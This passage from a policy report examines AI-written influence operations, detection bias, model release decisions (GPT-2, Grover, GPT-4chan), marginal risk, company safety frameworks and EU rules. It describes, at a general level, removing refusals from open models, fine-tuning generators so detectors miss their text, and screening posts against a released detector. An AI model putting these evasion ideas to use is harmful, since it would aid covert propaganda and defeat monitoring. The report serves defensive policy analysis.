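The size of this bias depends on how often each kind of operation gets caught. Suppose 100 operations are active, half using commercial assistants and half using private models. If investigators expose 40% of the first group but only 10% of the second, they will find 20 operations that use commercial assistants and five that use private models. Commercial assistants would then account for 80% of the known cases but only 50% of all active operations. Nobody knows the actual detection rates, so the published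 cases can't show which kind is more common.

Careless operators are also easier to catch. CopyCop's operators published articles that still contained their model's comments. The Iranian users hid their locations with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. A team that checked its articles before publication and kept its employer's name out of its requests might not appear in any of these reports.

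This bias probably makes specialised generators look rarer than they are. An operator with the money and skill to fine-tune a private model is likely to be more careful in other ways. Its posts would also be much harder to recognise as machine-written, if the experiments by Dawkins and colleagues are a good guide. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such operations don't exist.

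Investigators outside the AI companies can correct some of the bias, as they did with CopyCop. Model Republic exposed The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous American news site that no AI company had reported. The site sent interview questions from a reporter who almost certainly didn't exist. One recipient forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI safety group, who ran it through the AI-text detector Pangram. Tom's Hardware reports that a scan of the site's 94 articles classified 69% as entirely machine-written. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore calls the site's apparent links to OpenAI circumstantial.

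Finding sites with a text detector also introduces bias. The detector, Pangram, caught ordinary machine-written text, but it might have missed a site that used a well-disguised fine-tuned model.

Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable, not typical misuse. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on Chinese accounts that had tried to stir up opposition to data centres in the United States. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is not a neutral party, because it wants to build such centres. OpenAI's report didn't claim that China was driving American opposition, though. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI couldn't tell why the operators had used American models rather than Chinese ones, so even a company that can read an operator's requests may not learn why the operator chose its model.

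It is also hard to know what users do after a ban. After OpenAI disrupted a Russian operation called Stop News, it found that people apparently connected to the operation had returned and were generating fewer images and more text. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about a banned user who had come back. These people kept using commercial assistants, but others may have moved to private models, where neither company would have seen them.

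### Reach and opinion

DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion. The exposed cases don't settle the question. The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, and a story can spread widely because people are mocking or debunking it. Operators' own reports are also weak evidence, since the Russians in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

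Where companies do have audience figures, the numbers are often small. One Telegram post that Claude wrote for a Sputnik Moldova channel received about 2,000 views. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a short message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points. If the post had the same effect on 2,000 different Moldovans, the average shift across the country's roughly 2.4 million people would be about 0.005 points (2,000 × 6.1 / 2,400,000). Russian outlets also published versions of the story elsewhere, so its total effect could have been larger. But even a hundred times as many readers would have moved the average by only about half a point, and real readers probably paid less attention than participants in an experiment.

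Some operations do reach large audiences. Recorded Future reports that CopyCop's targeted stories regularly get high engagement from real users and have entered mainstream political debate. But people had fabricated most of those stories, and influencers gave them an audience by sharing them. A better text generator would have improved the rewritten news on sites that hardly anyone visited.

Exposed campaigns may have had effects that investigators missed. Most investigations of them didn't measure opinion, and a shift too small for a survey to detect could still decide a close election. A campaign can also do harm without persuading anyone, for example by forcing officials to spend time denying a forged document. Researchers could learn more by surveying people in a target country before and after a campaign and recording who had seen its material. Investigators usually identify a campaign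 too late for the first survey, but AI companies sometimes discover one while its operators are still preparing it.

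## How release decisions have been made and what the evidence implies

The decision to release a model's weights is the developer's last chance to limit misuse. The releases of GPT-2, Grover and GPT-4chan are especially useful as evidence because people expected these models to produce propaganda or abuse.

### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to fabricate news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It therefore released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

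Solaiman and colleagues report that during those nine months, OpenAI gave four outside research groups early access to the larger versions. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute looked at extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning. Each group signed a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface to generate text, or both.

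In Cornell's first test, readers found hand-picked news stories from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions were rated credible around 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up, credibility improved less between the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. By November, OpenAI had some reason to think that the last release would add little.

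OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press had covered it, but these discussions had declined by mid-May. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI found no clear evidence that they shared malicious code, and it found no large-scale misuse.

The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 was weak evidence about influence operations, because the monitoring covered the people least able to run one. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. GPT-2 could have been too weak to be useful, or capable operators could have kept quiet about using it.

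OpenAI released the largest version partly because it had useful applications, such as completing computer code, and partly because others could build it anyway. Students at two universities had already replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its copy. OpenAI had tried to find out how other replication efforts were going but mostly couldn't, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. So it had to guess how much its delay was achieving.

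The delay in releasing GPT-2 did give defenders time to learn about detection. A simple statistical detector that used GPT-2's own probabilities was 83–85% accurate on text from the original model. When OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept the original model as the detector, accuracy fell to 76%. OpenAI therefore knew before the final release that a privately fine-tuned copy would be harder to detect.

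### Grover

When Zellers and colleagues released Grover in June 2019, they published the weights of the smaller versions and shared the largest with research teams that applied for it. More than 30 teams received it, compared with OpenAI's four partners.

Zellers gave three reasons for releasing Grover in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). The first was that Grover wasn't good enough to do much damage, because propagandists need articles that stay tightly on message, and getting them from Grover would take a lot of human labour. The second was that withholding it wouldn't stop a serious adversary, since the largest version cost only $35,000 to train. The third was that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build defences.

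Zellers was dissatisfied with the vetting. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the team had made up its own rules, which another laboratory with a stronger generator might not follow. Zellers suggested that the research community set the rules instead, perhaps by letting reviewers study a smaller model and vote on whether to release the larger one.

The restriction lasted about three months, until the team released the largest version of Grover to everyone on 17 September 2019. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues explained in the notes to their *code for Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that other large language models had become public in the meantime, so they saw little harm in a full release. They still required an application for access to the news articles used to train Grover, but they published the code for building a similar collection.

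### Does releasing a generator arm defenders?

Zellers's best-known argument for release is that Grover was the best detector of its own articles. This helps a platform if a propagandist downloads Grover and uses it unchanged. But Zellers also predicts that a serious adversary probably wouldn't use Grover's weights and could afford to train a bigger model. If so, defenders would usually be using Grover to check text from other generators, and its accuracy on its own articles would be a poor guide to its accuracy on that text.

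Later evidence supports this objection. The transfer tests by Dawkins and colleagues showed that even a closely related model is an imperfect substitute for a private fine-tuned one, and that statistical detectors transfer particularly badly. OpenAI found that detectors trained on text from a larger GPT-2 did well on text from smaller versions, but detectors trained on a smaller version did worse on text from larger ones. A research team that releases a modest generator may therefore leave defenders unprepared for an adversary with a better one.

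A second, more convincing version of the argument is that researchers need a realistic generator to experiment with, even if no propagandist ever uses it. Defenders who practised on a fine-tuned model did much better in the transfer tests than those who practised only on ordinary models. However, they needed only the model's posts, not its weights.

OpenAI's detector also worked without the generator's weights. OpenAI trained RoBERTa, which has a different design from GPT-2, on samples of GPT-2's text. In tests on passages of several hundred words, the detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. It consistently beat a detector built from a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. Solaiman and colleagues point out that this partly contradicts the Grover paper's conclusion that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself.

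Some detectors need a model's weights because they rely on word probabilities. But in the experiments described earlier, the most useful weights were usually those of the general model the propagandist had started from.

The argument for releasing Grover supports releasing general models more strongly than specialised ones. If the base model is already public, a defender with a large sample of the specialised model's text gains little from having the specialised model's weights too.

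### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is the model behind the 4chan incident described earlier. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an openly available general model, on posts from the forum's politically extreme board, /pol/. According to The Gradient (2022), Kilcher presented the project in a video on 3 June 2022 and published the model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. He also published code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots that had posted on 4chan.

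4chan users were confused at first, but they soon identified the bots without a text detector because the bots posted so often on the board. Kilcher recalled that people wondered why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread.

Hugging Face found the decision harder. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the company's reasoning in *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer opened on the model's page. Delangue thought the 4chan experiment was inappropriate, but the company initially left the model up because the model's documentation and the video warned of its problems, and because researchers might learn from it. The company disabled only the demonstration tool, which let visitors try the model in a web browser.

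One participant in the discussion objected that the demonstration was less dangerous than the weights, because a visitor could use it to produce one message at a time, whereas anyone who downloaded the weights could produce tens of thousands. Hugging Face then quickly added a feature to restrict who could download a model, and soon afterwards, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported, it blocked all downloads indefinitely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

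Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before publishing the model, but the restriction feature wasn't ready. An employee later said the company probably should have asked for a delay. A short delay would have inconvenienced researchers very little and been far more effective than removing the model afterwards.

Kilcher could also easily have served researchers without releasing the model publicly. He asked anyone who wanted the records of the bots' conversations to contact him, and could have done the same for the model. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed copying the rules for sensitive medical data, under which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. The Gradient lists four earlier projects in which researchers trained models to generate hate speech in order to improve its detection, but did not release the models.

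According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, 360 people signed the statement against the project. But the model's host was the only organisation that could act on such objections. People who fine-tune a model at home usually have no safety team or release policy, so for small specialised models a host's rules may matter more than a developer's.

### What a release adds

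Kilcher's defence, in the discussion on Hugging Face, was to ask for one concrete harm that people could do with GPT-4chan and couldn't do with GPT-2 or GPT-J. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, which Sayash Kapoor and other researchers applied to open models in 2024. The comparison between a world with the release and one without it can be written as

marginal risk = n₁h₁ − n₀h₀

where n₀ is the number of influence operations expected without the release and h₀ is the average harm each one does, while n₁ and h₁ are the same quantities with the release. Suppose there would otherwise be 40 operations, each doing 10 units of harm. If a release brings in two more operators and makes every operation 5% more harmful, the total rises from 400 to 441. The two newcomers account for only about half of the increase, because the release also helps the operators who were already active.

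Kilcher's question was mainly about what was possible, and the critics' best reply was that the release reduced the effort needed to produce abuse. GPT-4chan was ready to use, so someone who could write simple programs but knew nothing about AI could skip the training. Kilcher's project had taken about three months. In the formula, the release could raise n even if it left h unchanged. Kilcher also argued that nobody had documented any harm, but only a few days had passed, and investigators can rarely tell which model wrote an abusive post.

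The same comparison leads to different conclusions for different kinds of model. A generator fine-tuned on everyday tweets takes so little time and money to make that publishing one would save a competent operator almost nothing, though it might help a few beginners. Publishing it could also help defenders slightly, since a propagandist who used the public version instead of making a private one would be using a model that everyone could study.

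A model specialised for persuasion is a stronger candidate for restriction. Few operators could collect the data that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model, but anyone who obtained the finished reward model could use it to make a small private model more persuasive.

The marginal risk of releasing a general open-weight model depends on what other open models can already do. The first good one adds a lot of risk, because operators can run it privately and adapt it to any task, as CopyCop's operators apparently did. Today, another open model of similar quality would add little, since operators already have several to choose from. A model that wrote much better propaganda in a language that existing models handle badly would add more.

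The developer of an open model needs to compare it with older open models after removing the refusals from each. A new model that refuses to write propaganda may look harmless next to an older one that doesn't, but a propagandist would remove the refusals before comparing them.

Repeating this argument for every release can also hide a large cumulative effect. If each of ten releases cuts the cost of running an operation by 10% compared with the one before, together they cut it by about 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Something like this happened in 2019, when the Grover team pointed to other public models and OpenAI then pointed to replications of GPT-2. Each decision was reasonable given the others, but nobody had decided whether the combined result was acceptable. Developers could reduce this problem by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the situation before language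 models.

### Developers' own rules

Several AI companies have published frameworks that commit them to testing new models for severe risks, but these frameworks have treated persuasion inconsistently. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi quoted this argument in *OpenAI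 Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found it unconvincing.

Influence operations fit the criteria poorly. The "net new" test is close to a marginal-risk test, and ordinary propaganda is not new. Most operations also work slowly enough for someone to expose them. But the criteria were designed to choose which risks to prepare for, so a risk that fails them isn't necessarily small.

Another change in the same update matters more for specialised generators. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can make a model's text harder to detect, and a developer that tests only the original model would miss this effect.

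OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework includes influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation". It sets three tiers of severity for each of the other main risks, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand.

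The exposed operations give this view some support. OpenAI found several of them by monitoring ChatGPT, but it can't monitor a model that a propagandist runs privately.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In the current version (Google, 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework*), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such a model's weights, partly because these harms develop slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

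The definition refers to people's interactions with the model, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes the concern as direct interactions between humans and AI. This would cover a chatbot that talks voters out of their views, but probably not a model that writes five hundred comments about a bypass, because the readers never talk to it.

Google uses two comparisons, which partly addresses the problem of repeated small steps. To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it considers what other public models can do, and reasons that its release probably adds little risk if equally capable models have few safeguards. Under its 2025 update, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system, but only after it confirms that the situation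 has changed and announces the adjustment. It promises to remain more protective than the competitor.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET notes that the code's safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess before putting a model on the market.

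But the chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules. The law presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations.

A small propaganda model would fall far below this limit. A common rule of thumb is

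training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the limit. If a propagandist then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 posts of 40 tokens each, that adds only about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations, a negligible amount. No threshold based on computing power could cover the fine-tuning without also covering millions of harmless projects.

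The AI Act's transparency duties have no such limit in the published summaries. According to the law firm Cobalt (2026), anyone who uses AI to create text on matters of public interest must generally disclose that it is artificial. Companies that supply generative systems must mark what the systems produce. The core duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed other deadlines in the Act but kept the August date, according to a separate Cobalt article. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL.

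The EU's labelling requirement is more likely to affect a business with an address and customers in Europe, such as the French advertising company that ran about 70 fake news sites. An undeclared Russian news network will ignore it. Regulators could penalise a company like the French one for hiding its use of AI without proving that any article was false or changed anyone's mind. They would still need evidence that a machine wrote the text, which may be hard to get for short posts from a fine-tuned model.

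The Act also bans some manipulative systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists this ban first among the prohibited practices. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, covers systems that distort people's behaviour in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm, including harm that builds up over time. A small model could qualify, but a regulator would struggle to show that a single model that writes posts was likely to do significant harm, because most investigations of exposed operations never measured opinion, let alone behaviour.

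| Rule | Would it cover a small, privately fine-tuned propaganda model? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No. It no longer tracks persuasion |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No, although monitoring could catch a model fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service |
| Google's manipulation threshold | No. It applies to Google's frontier models and to manipulation through conversation |
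| EU code of practice | No. It would cover the original model if that was advanced enough |
| EU transparency duties | Yes, for use within the EU's reach, but a covert operator would ignore them |
| EU ban on manipulative systems | Possibly, if significant harm was likely |

Google's framework and the EU code could still affect such a model indirectly. If a company tested altered copies of a powerful open-weight model before release, it would learn something about any propaganda model that others might make from it. The frameworks mostly cover what the company itself is about to deploy, so whether such testing happens depends on how seriously evaluators take modified copies. OpenAI does say it treats its measurements of a model's abilities as a lower limit on what people may later get out of the model.

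### What each release option costs defenders

A researcher who has built a specialised generator to study propaganda has four main options.

| Option | What defenders can do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | Measure word probabilities, generate any text they need and study altered copies | Any chance of keeping the model from propagandists |
| Share the weights with vetted teams | The same, if they are approved | Time spent on applications and contracts, and the help of anyone who is turned away |
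| Publish only outputs or a detector | Train a detector, or use the one supplied | Word probabilities, and the ability to test new subjects or styles |
| Withhold everything | Build an imitation of their own | The time this takes, and any way to check how close the imitation is |

Vetting becomes riskier as it becomes more generous. Solaiman and colleagues noted that each additional partner raises the chance of a leak or a hack. If each team independently has a probability q of leaking the model, then the chance of at least one leak among n teams is

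1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If each team given access had a 1% risk of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% for four teams, as with GPT-2, and 26% for thirty, as with Grover. Nobody knows the real probability, but the comparison shows why a developer might vet teams more strictly when a leak would do more damage.

Solaiman and colleagues also found that negotiating a separate agreement with each partner was slow. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models under the same terms, as geneticists do when they share data. This would particularly help small newsrooms and universities, which can't spend months on contracts. It would also partly address Zellers's complaint that each laboratory invents its own rules.

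Publishing outputs avoids the risk of a leak and can still be useful. In May 2019, OpenAI published samples from all four versions of GPT-2, including the two largest, whose weights it was still withholding. This let other researchers begin work on the largest model six months before they could download it. A simple detector based on word frequencies could correctly identify between 74% and 97% of passages, depending on the model's size and the sampling method.

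But the samples have to be varied. OpenAI found that a detector trained on text produced with one method of choosing words could do badly on text produced with another. Training on text from a mixture of methods improved detection, including of text from a fine-tuned model. For propaganda research, a useful collection would also need posts from several fine-tuned models, on many subjects and in other languages as well as English. Puccetti and colleagues have made a small start by publishing passages of Italian news.

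Releasing a detector is more useful to people who lack the skill to train one, such as journalists, but it also helps propagandists. A propagandist could test every post and discard those the detector flags. With the classifier that caught 12.9% of a fine-tuned model's posts, they would discard only about one post in eight, and the classifier would catch none of the rest. A company that runs a detector as an online service can at least limit how many texts each customer checks.

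For a generator that imitates ordinary social media users, publishing outputs and sharing the weights with vetted teams seems best. Defenders would get most of the benefit, and the few who need the weights could apply for them. Full secrecy would be wasteful, because other researchers can make a similar model for the price of a meal and would repeat the work. Open release would do only modest harm for the same reason, but it would add little for defenders.

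Withholding persuasion data and the models trained on them is easier to justify. A propagandist would find an imitation expensive to build, and defenders don't need the reward model to detect text from models trained with it. They need to know how much more persuasive the reward model makes a small open-weight model, but researchers can publish that measurement without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with the campaign scores of its helpful-only versions.
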